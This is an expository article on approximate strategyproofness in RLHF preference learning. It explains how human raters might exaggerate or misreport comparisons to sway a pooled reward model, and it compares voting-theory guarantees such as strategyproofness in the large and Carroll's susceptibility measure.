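# Approximate strategyproofness in preference learning from large and small rater pools

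## How ratings are pooled, and why a rater might misreport

A rule that turns many people's reports into one decision is approximately strategyproof if no one can gain more than a small amount by reporting false preferences. The idea comes from voting theory and economics, but it also applies to preference learning, in which machine learning systems learn from human judgments about which of two outputs is better. Developers of large language models use such judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters who give them do not all want the same thing, but the developer usually trains one model for everybody. A rater who cares how the model turns out therefore has some reason to misreport a judgment. The strength of that reason depends partly on how many other raters there are.

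### From comparisons to a policy

In RLHF, a rater usually sees a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. People are often better at comparing two options than at putting a number on either, according to *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025). Some projects also ask how strong the preference is. For a public NVIDIA dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had raters score each pair from −3 (the left response is much better) to 3 (the right response is much better).

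The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns these choices into rewards. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item has a hidden strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r gives

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))).

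The judge's choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of 0, the judge is equally likely to pick either item. With a gap of 1, the judge picks the item with the higher reward about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most likely by minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(−gap)) over all the comparisons, where the gap is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one. A neural network computes the rewards, so it can also score responses that no rater has seen.

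One variant, the scaled loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), multiplies the penalty on each comparison by the strength the rater gave it, so a preference of 3 counts three times as much as a preference of 1. The stated aim is accuracy, since raters make more mistakes on close calls. But the weighting also gives a rater who wants to move the result a reason to report a slight preference as a strong one.

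The ordinary loss ignores who made which comparison, so the developer fits one reward function, called a pooled reward model, to the reports of all raters together. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compare this to postulating a single user whose preferences equal the population's average. They imagine a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A model that cannot tell people apart can either always give the majority's answer or mix the answers and disappoint everyone about half the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and on which two reasonable people may differ. Averaging would be harmless if these differences were only noise around a correct answer. Because they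 can be more than noise, fitting one reward function to them amounts to holding a vote. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the rewards rank the responses as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, would.

The last step trains the policy, the model's rule for choosing responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this training. If training reaches the optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(beta × reward). Beta is called the temperature, though strictly it is an inverse temperature, since a larger beta makes the policy favour the higher reward more sharply. Suppose the old model gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ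 by 0.1. The new policy then gives the better one about 52% of the time at a beta of 1, 73% at a beta of 10, and more than 99% at a beta of 50. At a high beta, a rater who can reverse a small reward gap can therefore switch the model from almost always giving one response to almost always giving the other.

### The welfare-optimal rule

Determining whether a rater gains by lying requires a measure of the rater's utility. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give each of k raters their own reward function. A rater's utility from a policy is the average reward that the rater's function assigns to the policy's responses. Welfare is the mean utility over the k raters. The welfare-optimal rule picks the response or policy with the highest average reward across raters. The developer cannot observe raters' true rewards, so the rule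 has to use the rewards they report.

Pooled comparisons are a poor basis for this rule. Suppose a third of the raters favour response a by a reward gap of 4, while the rest favour b by a gap of about 1.05. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons split almost evenly, although a's average reward is higher by about 0.63. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that populations with different welfare can produce identical comparison data unless choice probabilities rise linearly with the reward gap.

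One remedy is to record who gave each rating. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, estimate a separate reward function for each party, which may be a person or a group, and then combine them under an explicit welfare measure such as the average. Their method is pessimistic, meaning that it judges each policy by the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. With unlimited data, the pessimism no longer affects the result, and the version that uses the average becomes the welfare-optimal rule. Their guarantees assume that raters do not respond strategically.

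### Misreports and strategyproofness

A rater misreports by deliberately reporting something other than their true preference in order to change the result. Careless mistakes do not count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and only the last two groups misreport in this sense. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that raters of a language model might misreport to amplify biases and reinforce narratives they favour, but they do not measure how common this is.

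A rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting as choosing a false reward function and labelling every pair as a person with that reward function would. Truthful labelling must give the rater at least as much expected utility as labelling from any false reward function. They don't define misreporting as flipping single labels, because a rater who changes labels afterwards might just be correcting noise. The definition therefore doesn't cover a rater who flips labels in a pattern that no reward function would produce.

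Their appendix gives a two-rater example in which averaging fails the test. Each response has two features, which are unnamed in the paper and called brevity and warmth here. Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). A rater's reward for a response is the sum of its features, weighted by that rater's weights. Rater 1 has weights (1, 0) and cares only about brevity, while rater 2 has weights (0, 1) and cares only about warmth. The example assumes enough comparisons for the developer to recover each rater's reported weights exactly.

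| Reported reward | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, truthful, weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2, truthful, weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average when both are truthful | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Rater 1, misreporting weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Average after the misreport | 1/4 | 3/8 |

If both raters report truthfully, a wins and rater 1's utility is 1/2. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, b wins, and rater 1's utility by their true weights rises to 3/4. Rater 2's utility falls from 1/2 to 0, and true welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8. In a second example, where rater 2 weighs both features equally, the same lie succeeds against a rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off rater.

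Rater 1 does not need to lie by much, since any reported weight on warmth below −1/2 flips the choice. They truly prefer b by a gap of 1/4 and report a gap of 3/4, so the lie exaggerates their preference without reversing it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they label b the winner in about 68% of comparisons with a, compared with about 56% if they were honest. Detecting this difference would take many repeated comparisons.

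Kleine Buening and colleagues also extend the problem beyond two raters, with an example for any k. All raters but one want response a. The remaining rater claims the strongest allowed preference for a feature that nobody values, and on which b happens to score highly. The averaging rule switches to b, and welfare falls from near its maximum to near zero, while the misreporting rater gains very little. But the example makes the other raters' preferences milder as their number grows, so that together they weigh about as much as one rater at full strength. It therefore shows that a large k alone does not protect the rule, but not that one rater can overturn a large pool with strong preferences.

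Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best achievable welfare, where k is the number of raters. Collecting more comparisons does not raise this limit. This limit is why theorists turn to weaker guarantees, under which a rater may still gain by misreporting, but only slightly or by an amount that shrinks as the pool grows.

### Two responses and a sum

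We can drop the features from the two-rater case, because the outcome depended only on how strongly each rater claimed to prefer one response. In the simpler example, k raters compare two responses, a and b. Each rater reports a number between −1 and 1 for how much better a is than b, and the model picks a if the reports sum to more than zero and b otherwise. If the reports are honest, this rule is welfare-optimal, because a positive sum means that a has the higher average reward. The example is invented, and the numbers calculated from it do not come from any of the works cited.

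In this form, the two raters above report −1/4 and 1/2, the sum is 1/4, and the model picks a. The lie changes −1/4 to −3/4, so the sum becomes −1/4 and the model picks b.

With three raters whose true preferences are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.5, the sum is −0.2 and the model picks b. If the rater at 0.2 reports 1 instead, the sum rises to 0.6 and the model picks a. That rater gains 0.2 and the rater at −0.5 loses 0.5. Reporting a mild preference at the greatest allowed strength is called exaggeration. Under the sum rule, it can never hurt a rater who prefers a, because a higher report either moves the choice to a or leaves it unchanged.

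Raters can gain by exaggerating because the developer takes the strength of their preferences into account. The developer could remove this incentive by counting only the sign of each report. With just two responses, such a majority vote is strategyproof, since no rater can do better than to vote for the response they prefer. (The 1/k result concerns problems with more than two responses.) But in the three-rater case, the vote would pick a by two to one, although the total preference favours b.

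Real pipelines come fairly close to this set-up. Wang and colleagues collected three to five scores for each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and averaged them. They dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. This filter can remove a lone exaggerator's score when there are five raters, but with only three there are no spare scores to discard, so a mild exaggeration enters the average.

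### Raters and comparisons per rater

A developer can collect more data by recruiting more raters, which raises k, or by asking each rater to judge more pairs, which raises n, the number of comparisons per rater. Barreto and colleagues bound the error in predicting the wider population's preferences. With k fixed, their bound stays above zero however large n becomes, because more comparisons from the same raters don't make those raters more representative of the population. As k grows, the bound goes to zero at a rate of 1/√k, even if each rater judges a single pair. For a fixed total of k × n comparisons, the bound is smallest at n = 1.

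Their analysis assumes that raters answer honestly, but n and k also affect incentives differently. A larger n gives a more exact estimate of what each rater reports, even if the report is a lie. In the two-rater example, n was practically unlimited and the misreport succeeded in full. A larger k reduces the influence of each report, and in the running example one rater can shift the average by at most 2/k. But n can matter for truthfulness under other rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method built on medians, and their bound on the gain from lying under it shrinks as n grows but not as k grows. So the claim that lying stops helping a rater "with enough data" means little unless we know which number is growing and under which rule.

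Even k can be ambiguous. The NVIDIA dataset drew on more than 6,400 raters and holds 40,476 pairs, but only three to five people scored each pair, so each rater made roughly 19 to 32 comparisons on average. Whether a rater counts as one of five or one of 6,400 depends on how far the reward model generalizes from judgments of one pair to other pairs.

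## Three weaker guarantees and how they differ

Economists have defined several guarantees that a rater can gain only a little by lying, and three of them matter for pooled ratings. The three differ in how small the gain must be and in which reports from the other raters they cover. Epsilon-incentive-compatibility caps the gain in a pool of a given size. Asymptotic strategyproofness requires that cap to shrink to zero as the pool grows. Strategyproofness in the large also concerns growing pools, but it averages the gain over what the other raters might report.

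### Formal definitions

Suppose each of k raters reports one preference from a finite list. In the example with responses a and b, the list could be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Write t for a rater's true preference, t′ for a false one, and R for the reports of the other k − 1 raters. The rule turns the reports into a policy, f_k(t, R) if the rater is honest and f_k(t′, R) if not. The rater's utility u_t lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the policy and the rater's own preference. A rater who would think differently after learning what the others believe falls outside this set-up. The gain from the lie is

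G_k(t, t′, R) = u_t(f_k(t′, R)) − u_t(f_k(t, R)).

A strategyproof rule keeps G_k at or below zero for every t, t′ and R. A rule is epsilon-incentive-compatible, or epsilon-strategyproof, if

G_k(t, t′, R) ≤ ε for every t, t′ and R.

This condition applies to one rule at one pool size and takes the worst case over the rater's true preference, the lie and the other raters' reports, without averaging or taking a limit.

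Asymptotic strategyproofness describes a family of rules, one for each pool size. Liu and Pycia (2012), in *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives in Large Markets*, call a family asymptotically strategyproof if the rule for each size is ε(k)-strategyproof and the numbers ε(k) go to zero as k grows. In the notation above,

the largest value of G_k(t, t′, R), over all t, t′ and R, goes to 0 as k → ∞.

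The worst case is as severe as before, and only the pool size changes. A developer with five raters therefore has an epsilon for that pool, but not the limit that applies as a pool grows. Liu and Pycia trace the idea to a 1976 analysis by John Roberts and Andrew Postlewaite. Later authors proved the property for large exchange economies in which prices balance supply and demand.

Strategyproofness in the large comes from Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*. The reports of the other raters are now independent random draws from a distribution m that gives every preference on the list a positive probability, a property known as full support. A family of rules is strategyproof in the large if, for every such m and every ε > 0, there is a pool size k₀ such that

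the average of G_k(t, t′, R) over R drawn from m is at most ε, for every k ≥ k₀ and every t and t′.

The condition averages over the others' reports and must hold for every true preference, every lie and every distribution m. Because k₀ is chosen after m, a pool large enough for one distribution may be far too small for another. A working version of the paper, Azevedo and Budish (2016), also requires that each agent's outcome depend only on their own report and on how many people made each report, so no rater's vote counts more than another's.

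The term "strategyproof in the large" does not always have this meaning. Mennle and Seuken (2018), in *Partial Strategyproofness*, use it for a simplified version that omits the average over R and, as they note, is more demanding than the original. A reader who meets the term in a paper on preference learning should check whether the definition there averages over the other raters.

### Ex post and interim gains

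An ex post guarantee takes the worst case over R, the other raters' reports, so it holds even if the rater has seen all of them before answering. An interim guarantee takes an average over R, for a rater who knows their own preference but has only a probability distribution over everyone else's.

The sum rule shows how far apart the two can be. Let a rater's utility be 0 for the response they like less and the strength of their preference for the other. A rater whose true preference is 0.5 reports 1. If the others' reports sum to 0 or more, a wins either way, and if they sum to −1 or less, b wins either way. The lie changes the winner only when the others' reports sum to exactly −0.5. An honest report then brings the total to 0 and b wins, while the lie brings it to 0.5 and a wins, so the rater gains 0.5 by lying.

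For any number of raters k ≥ 2, one rater might report −0.5 while the rest report 0. The largest ex post gain under the sum rule is then 0.5 regardless of k, so the rule is not asymptotically strategyproof.

Suppose the rater thinks that each of the others is equally likely to report any of the five values. With two other raters, 4 of the 25 combinations sum to −0.5, so the average gain is 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08. With 100 others, the chance of that exact sum is about 2.8%, and the average gain falls to about 0.014. These figures follow from the rules of the example, not from the works cited. For any full-support distribution, the average gain goes to zero as the pool grows, so the sum rule is strategyproof in the large.

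How soon it gets there depends on the distribution. Suppose nearly everyone is indifferent, so that each other rater reports 0 with probability 98.97%, −0.5 with probability 1%, and each of the remaining three values with probability 0.01%. Among 100 such raters, the chance that the reports sum to exactly −0.5 is about 36%, and the average gain from the same lie is about 0.18, nearly thirteen times the gain in the evenly spread pool of the same size. A much larger pool would shrink this gain too, but it would still be too small for some even more indifferent population. No single pool size works for every distribution, and strategyproofness in the large does not require one. Azevedo and Budish mention related work by the economist Gabriel Carroll, who also judges lies interim but compares voting rules by how fast the worst-case incentive to lie falls to zero.

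The guarantee depends on the randomness of the draws as well as on their average. Azevedo and Budish illustrate this with coin tosses. As the number of fair coin tosses grows, the influence of any one toss on the distribution of the number of heads shrinks to zero. If a market instead grows in a fixed pattern that keeps heads and tails exactly balanced, one person's choice can still decide which side has the majority. The guarantee also assumes that raters report independently, so it does not cover a group that agrees in advance on what to report.

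### The order of strength

Asymptotic strategyproofness implies strategyproofness in the large. If a lie gains at most ε(k) against every possible R, it also gains at most ε(k) on average over any distribution of R, and this bound goes to zero. The sum rule shows that the converse is false.

Strategyproofness in the large in turn implies approximate Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility. This weaker condition requires honesty to be nearly optimal only against the true distribution, which all participants are assumed to know. If that distribution has full support and people's preferences are drawn from it independently, it is among the distributions m already covered by strategyproofness in the large.

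Here too the converse fails, as an example with school places shows. School places make a better example than a shared model because each pupil gets their own assignment, so their report affects their own outcome however many others apply. Azevedo and Budish analyse a one-round version of the Boston mechanism, a method of assigning pupils to schools. Each pupil applies to one school, and a school with too many applicants holds a lottery. In an invented case, two schools, North and South, each have places for 40% of the pupils. Every pupil values their favourite school at 1, the other at 0.6 and no place at 0.

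If half the pupils prefer North and half prefer South, an honest applicant has an 80% chance of a place and an expected utility of 0.8. Applying to the other school would give 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so honesty is optimal. But if 80% apply to North, an honest North applicant has a 50% chance of a place and an expected utility of 0.5. South now has spare places, so applying there gives a certain 0.6. Lying gains 0.1 whether there are a hundred pupils or a million. The mechanism is therefore truthful under the first set of beliefs but manipulable in the large under the second.

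Azevedo and Budish also prove that a designer can often close this gap. People report their preferences, and the mechanism works out the distribution of those reports and plays the equilibrium strategy for that distribution on each person's behalf. In the invented case, with 80% of pupils reporting a preference for North, the mechanism would enter one in six of them for South instead. Two thirds of all pupils then compete for North, each with a 60% chance of a place, and South has room for everyone entered there. A pupil who prefers North expects a payoff of 0.6 from either school, and so gains nothing by pretending to prefer South.

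The construction reproduces the original equilibrium outcomes in the large-market limit if small changes in beliefs produce only small changes in outcomes. Unlike a mechanism built around one assumed distribution, it also remains truthful if other people misreport, because it responds to the actual reports.

### The case for the interim version

Azevedo and Budish chose the intermediate condition partly because of what participants in a large market can know. People may have a sense, possibly mistaken, of how preferences are distributed, but they do not know exactly what everyone else will report. An ex post guarantee is therefore stronger than necessary, since it protects against a manipulator with information that nobody has. A Bayes-Nash guarantee is too weak because it relies on everyone knowing the true distribution and calculating an equilibrium from it.

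Their other reason is that the ex post condition excludes too much. In a uniform-price auction, where all winners pay the same market-clearing price, there is always a knife-edge case in which a single bidder can move the price sharply by understating demand. The auction therefore fails the ex post condition at every size, although Azevedo and Budish cite evidence of very little underbidding in practice. Nearly all the mechanisms they classify as strategyproof in the large would fail asymptotic strategyproofness. Roberts and Postlewaite had handled the same difficulty by requiring approximate honesty only where prices respond continuously to reports.

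This description fits raters of a language model if they work separately. Someone judging answers to a question about immigration can guess from opinion polls how many other raters disagree, but cannot see their labels. But if the developer publishes the ratings while collection continues, or lets later raters see earlier scores, a late rater could work out whether the total is close to the tipping point, and the ex post gain would be the relevant one.

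### What epsilon measures

Mennle and Seuken point out that bounding gains is hard when people report only rankings, because different people's utilities are not on a common scale. The usual remedy is to assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. An epsilon of 0.01 then limits a rater's gain from misreporting to one hundredth of the widest range their utilities could span. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same epsilon would be a hundred times stricter.

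Liu and Pycia state their epsilon as a probability, in a setting where people rank objects and a lottery assigns them. A rule is epsilon-strategyproof if, for every k, no lie raises a person's chance of getting one of their top k objects by more than epsilon. This agrees with the utility version when utilities lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a person values three objects at 1, 0.4 and 0. Their expected utility is 0.6 times the chance of getting their favourite plus 0.4 times the chance of getting one of their top two. If a lie raises neither chance by more than 0.05, it raises expected utility by at most 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. For a language model's policy, one can likewise read epsilon as the most a lie can raise the probability that the model gives one of the rater's preferred responses.

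The rewards in Kleine Buening and colleagues' set-up have no such fixed range. Each rater's weights can have any length up to a limit B, and a larger limit allows larger gains. The rewards still have a unit, because the Bradley-Terry model ties reward gaps to choices. A rater would correctly order two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1 about 52.5% of the time, so a gain of 0.1 on a single prompt is barely noticeable. But a rater's utility is an average over prompts, and a lie that gains 0.1 on average may gain 10 on one prompt in a hundred and nothing on the others.

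A small epsilon also doesn't limit how often lying helps. Mennle and Seuken describe a rule that gives a person a fixed object most of the time and, with probability 1/k in a pool of k people, the object they ranked last. Nobody can gain more than 1/k by lying, so the rule meets even the ex post condition as k grows. Yet a person always does better by ranking a well-liked object last than by ranking honestly.

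Partial strategyproofness relaxes the condition by keeping honesty exactly optimal only for people whose preferences between any two objects differ by enough. Others can gain by misreporting. For one well-known assignment method with three people and three objects, the threshold is 3/4, so honesty is optimal for anyone who values each object at no more than 3/4 of the one ranked above it, counting the last choice as zero. The sum rule has a similar split, since a rater at 1 or −1 is already at the limit of the scale and cannot gain by exaggerating, while a rater at 0.5 can.

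Epsilon can also shrink as each rater makes more comparisons. For the median-based learner that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, the bound on a rater's gain from misreporting is a constant times κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n). Here d is the number of features, k is the number of raters, n is the number of comparisons per rater, δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails, and κ is larger when a rater's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Quadrupling n halves the bound, while adding raters raises it slightly. Five raters with thousands of comparisons each could therefore have a smaller epsilon than thousands of raters with five comparisons each.

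### Lying about rewards or about labels

That bound depends on what counts as a lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues define a lie as choosing a false reward function, which the rater does before labelling anything, so their definition is ex ante. The guarantee is ex post with respect to the other raters, because it holds for any data they provide, but it averages over the randomness in the rater's own labels.

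This definition requires an honest rater's labels to be noisy. In the two-rater example, rater 1 honestly names b the winner in only about 56% of comparisons with a. A rater with the same preference might think carefully and name b every time. Each label would be sincere, but together they would look like the labels of someone with a far stronger preference. The learner could not distinguish this rater from an exaggerator, and the definition would not count the labelling as honest.

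The definition also does not cover lies about individual labels, such as when a rater changes a few labels on prompts about one product. Raters cannot choose which pairs to judge or how many, because each rater gets a fixed list in this set-up.

For the median-based learner, the omission may matter less than it seems. The learner fits weights to each rater's labels separately, so almost any pattern of labels produces some set of fitted weights. A rater could usually get close to the same fit by labeling as if they held those weights. Choosing individual labels mainly lets the rater reach a particular fit without a random error of order 1/√n, which could be useful when there are few comparisons per rater. This is an inference from how the method works, and Kleine Buening and colleagues do not prove it. It also may not apply to a neural reward model fitted to everyone's labels at once, where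 a few chosen labels on rare prompts could have effects that are hard to predict.

The table sets the definitions side by side, with R again standing for the other raters' reports.

| Notion | Quantifiers | Limit taken | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-incentive-compatibility | Every true preference, every lie, every R | None; one rule at one pool size | Any lie worth more than ε, even against a very unlikely R |
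| Asymptotic strategyproofness | Every true preference, every lie, every R | k → ∞ | Any gain that stays above a fixed amount as the pool grows, even if it needs an exact coincidence in R |
| Strategyproofness in the large | Every true preference, every lie, every full-support distribution; average over independent draws of R | k → ∞, with the pool size needed depending on the distribution | Any lie that keeps paying on average against some full-support distribution of reports |
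| Approximate Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility | Every true preference, every lie; average over R from the one true distribution | k → ∞ in the comparison made here | Any lie that keeps paying on average when everyone knows the true distribution and the others are honest |
| Ex ante epsilon-strategyproofness in Kleine Buening and colleagues | Every false reward function, every R; average over the rater's own label noise | None in the definition; n → ∞ in the bound for the median-based learner | Any false reward function worth more than ε on average, but not label-by-label lies |

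## How one rater's chance of changing the outcome falls as the pool grows

How fast the average gain from a lie shrinks depends on how likely the other raters' reports are to come out near a tie. For the sum rule, this likelihood is easy to work out. Each report may now take any value between −1 and 1, and S is the sum of the other k − 1 reports. A rater whose true preference is 0.5 gets response a with an honest report if S is above −0.5, and with a report of 1 if S is above −1. The lie therefore changes the choice only if S falls between −1 and −0.5, and the rater then gains 0.5:

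average gain = 0.5 × P(−1 < S ≤ −0.5).

A report between 0.5 and 1 would cover only part of that range, so full exaggeration is the best lie. For a rater with any positive preference t, the range runs from −1 to −t and the gain is t. In a large pool, S is about equally likely to fall anywhere in such a short range, so the average gain is proportional to t × (1 − t), which is largest at t = 0.5. Raters at 0.1 and 0.9 gain on average about a third as much as a rater at 0.5, the first because the gain is small and the second because the range is narrow. These figures, and all the others for the sum rule below, are calculations on the invented example.

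### Three rates for the sum rule

Suppose the others report independently, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. By the central limit theorem, S then roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ√(k − 1). Near zero, the height of that curve is 1/(σ√(2π(k − 1))). Multiplying the height by the width of the range, 0.5, and by the gain, 0.5, gives

average gain ≈ 0.25 / (σ√(2πk)) ≈ 0.1 / (σ√k).

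With σ = 0.5, the gain is 0.2/√k, or 0.020 for 100 raters and 0.002 for 10,000, so a hundred times as many raters cut it only tenfold. With five raters, the normal curve is not flat across the range, and the area under it gives an average gain of about 0.075. The normal curve only roughly approximates the sum of four reports, but the error is small. If each of the other four raters is equally likely to report −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, the exact average gain is 0.064 and the approximation gives 0.061.

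The formula also explains why the gain fell so slowly in the earlier example of a nearly indifferent pool, where σ was close to zero. Strong disagreement has the opposite effect. If the other raters exaggerate, their reports move out to −1 and 1, σ doubles from 0.5 to 1, and a rater's gain from exaggerating as well halves.

Few raters can be sure that a question splits the pool evenly. Suppose instead that a rater thinks the pool's mean preference is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. S then spreads over a range about k wide, whereas before it stayed within a few multiples of √k of zero. The chance that S lands in a particular interval of width 0.5 is about 0.5/k, and the average gain is about 0.25/k, which is 0.0025 for 100 raters and 0.000025 for 10,000.

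The 1/k rate applies only when the uncertainty about the mean is larger than the randomness of individual reports. For a rater who is confident that the mean lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the 1/√k rate still applies in a pool of a few hundred. The 1/k rate begins to apply well above 2,500 raters, and even at 10,000 the average gain is 0.0012, more than half the evenly split figure.

If the rater knows the mean and it is not zero, the gain falls exponentially with k. Suppose the mean is 0.1, a slight lean towards a. S then centres on about 0.1k with a standard deviation of only 0.5√k, so zero lies 0.2√k standard deviations below the centre. The normal curve's height there is exp(−0.02k) times its peak, or exp(−kμ²/(2σ²)) times for a general mean μ. The normal curve is unreliable that far from its centre, but Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent reports between −1 and 1, bounds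 the chance of a negative S by about exp(−kμ²/2). For 10,000 raters and a mean of 0.1, this bound is about 2 × 10⁻²².

| Raters (k) | Mean known to be 0 | Mean uniform on −0.5 to 0.5 | Mean known to be 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |
| 10,000 | 0.0020 | 0.000025 | below 10⁻²¹ |

*Average gain for a rater whose true preference is 0.5 and who reports 1, with σ = 0.5.*

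With five raters, the belief hardly matters, and a lean can even make lying more attractive. If the mean is −0.1 instead of 0.1, the average gain from lying rises to 0.093, because the most likely sums are closer to the range in which the lie works.

Political scientists worked out these rates for elections, where a voter is pivotal if their vote changes the outcome, given how the others voted. I. J. Good and Lawrence Mayer derived the 1/k rate in 1975, and Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild contrasted it with the exponential one in 1981. Leung, Lui and Pass (2018) illustrate the contrast with a two-candidate election in *Voting with Coarse Beliefs*. The chance of being pivotal falls exponentially with the number of voters if a voter believes that each other person backs candidate A with probability exactly 0.51, but only as one over that number if the voter thinks the probability lies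 somewhere between 0.49 and 0.53.

When the lean is this slight, the exponential decay matters only in large pools. A 51% lean multiplies the chance of a tie by about exp(−0.0002k). With 10,000 voters, the chance is about 0.0011 if the lean is known and 0.0024 if it is uncertain. With a million voters, a tie is practically impossible if the lean is known, but still has a chance of about 1 in 40,000 if it is uncertain. Most rater pools are far smaller than a million, so a known lean protects them from a single rater's influence only on lopsided questions.

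The 1/k rate is probably the most realistic for a rater working alone on an unfamiliar pair of responses. Such a rater may also take their own preference as a sign of what others think, so someone who prefers a will expect the pool to lean towards a. This makes a near-tie seem less likely, but the gain still falls as 1/k. These rates all assume that raters report independently given the pool's lean and that their reports count equally.

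### Carroll's measure of susceptibility

A developer does not know what each rater believes about the others, and may want a guarantee that holds even for the belief that makes lying most attractive. Carroll (2012), in *Approaches to mechanism design with boundedly rational agents*, defines a rule's susceptibility to manipulation as the most expected utility a voter can gain by misreporting. Each voter ranks M candidates and believes that the others draw their rankings independently from some distribution. This maximum covers every true ranking, every false ranking and every such distribution. With utilities between 0 and 1, susceptibility can be read as a probability, like Liu and Pycia's epsilon.

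This measure is interim, but Carroll uses the worst-case distribution for each pool size. A susceptibility that goes to zero is therefore a stronger guarantee than strategyproofness in the large, because a single pool size is enough to keep the expected gain from misreporting below a given bound, whatever the rater believes about the others.

Under plurality, the candidate with the most first places wins. A voter gains most from misreporting when they believe that each other voter is equally likely to vote for either of two front-runners. If they prefer a third candidate, they should then vote for the front-runner they like better. Carroll (2013), in *A Quantitative Approach to Incentives*, proves that with three candidates the susceptibility is exactly the chance that the others split as evenly as possible. For k voters, this is about √(2/(πk)), or 0.08 for 100 voters and 0.008 for 10,000.

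Most of the other rules he analyses have the same 1/√k rate but a larger constant. The table gives his bounds for large k.

| Rule | How it picks a winner | Susceptibility | Six candidates, in units of 1/√k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | From √(2/(πk)) to √(M/(πk)) | 0.80 to 1.38 |
| Borda count | Most points, with one point for each candidate ranked lower | At least ⌈(M − 2)/2⌉ × √(2/(πk)) | At least 1.60 |
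| Black's rule | The candidate who beats every other head to head, or the Borda winner if there is none | As for Borda, for M ≥ 5 | At least 1.60 |
| Copeland's rule | Most head-to-head wins | At least about (M/3) × √(2/(πk)) | At least 1.60 |
| Fishburn's rule | Drops any candidate who loses to everyone that beats some rival, and to that rival too | At least (M − 3) × √(2/(πk)), for M ≥ 4 | At least 2.39 |
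| Single transferable vote | Repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes | At least √(2^(M − 1)/(πk)) | At least 3.19 |
| Minimax | The candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest | At least a constant × k^(−1/4), for M ≥ 4 | Falls more slowly than 1/√k |

Carroll stresses that some of these rules, which had a reputation for resisting manipulation, are more susceptible than plain plurality by his measure. He compares the rules under the worst belief for each, so we can't infer which rule voters would manipulate most often.

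The Borda result matters most for preference learning, because a pooled reward model with enough data ranks responses as the Borda count would. In Carroll's construction, the other voters all put the same two candidates on top and split evenly over which of them comes first. A manipulator who honestly ranks these two first and second gives the favourite a lead of one point. Moving the rival to the bottom increases that lead to M − 1 points. The lie succeeds when the rival's lead among the other voters falls between those two numbers. As with the sum rule, the chance of this is the width of the range multiplied by the height of the probability curve for the other voters' balance, but here the range widens with every candidate added. In RLHF, a rater could do something similar by labelling a strong rival response as the loser in every comparison. A larger set of candidate responses would let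 the rater exaggerate more.

Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) measure the room for exaggeration by asking how many copies of a voter's honest vote would have to be added to the election to get an outcome as good as the voter's best manipulation. In the running example, a rater at 0.5 who reports 1 does as well as with one extra honest vote, while a rater at 0.1 who reports 1 does as well as with nine. In Carroll's Borda construction, the lie is worth up to M − 2 extra votes. This count measures the strength of an exaggeration separately from the chance that it changes the outcome. Adding raters reduces that chance, but a rater at 0.1 can still have the influence of ten honest votes.

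For minimax, Carroll's construction uses a belief that changes with the size of the pool. Two rankings split nearly all the voters equally, and two others each have a share of only 1/√k. Carroll proves a bound with a constant of about 0.0002, which exceeds plurality's susceptibility only beyond a hundred trillion voters. But the proof is deliberately loose. Calculating the chance directly for his belief, which his appendix does not do, gives about 0.096 × k^(−1/4). This exceeds plurality's susceptibility once the pool reaches somewhere between 5,000 and 20,000 voters, so the slower decline could matter in a large pool.

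Under Carroll's measure, the sum rule does worse than all of these rules, because its susceptibility never falls. Suppose a rater at 0.5 believes that every other rater is almost indifferent and will report −0.75/(k − 1). Then S is −0.75, and the rater is certain to gain 0.5 by reporting 1, however large the pool is. This belief is far-fetched, but less extreme versions of it fit questions on which hardly anyone has a view. Rankings without ties rule it out, since each voter must put one candidate at least a full place above another. A rating scale without values near zero should work in the same way. For example, if every report has a strength of at least 1/3, a pool whose reports nearly cancel out must contain raters who disagree, and the gain falls at least as fast as 1/√k. The drawback is that raters who are truly indifferent have to pick a side.

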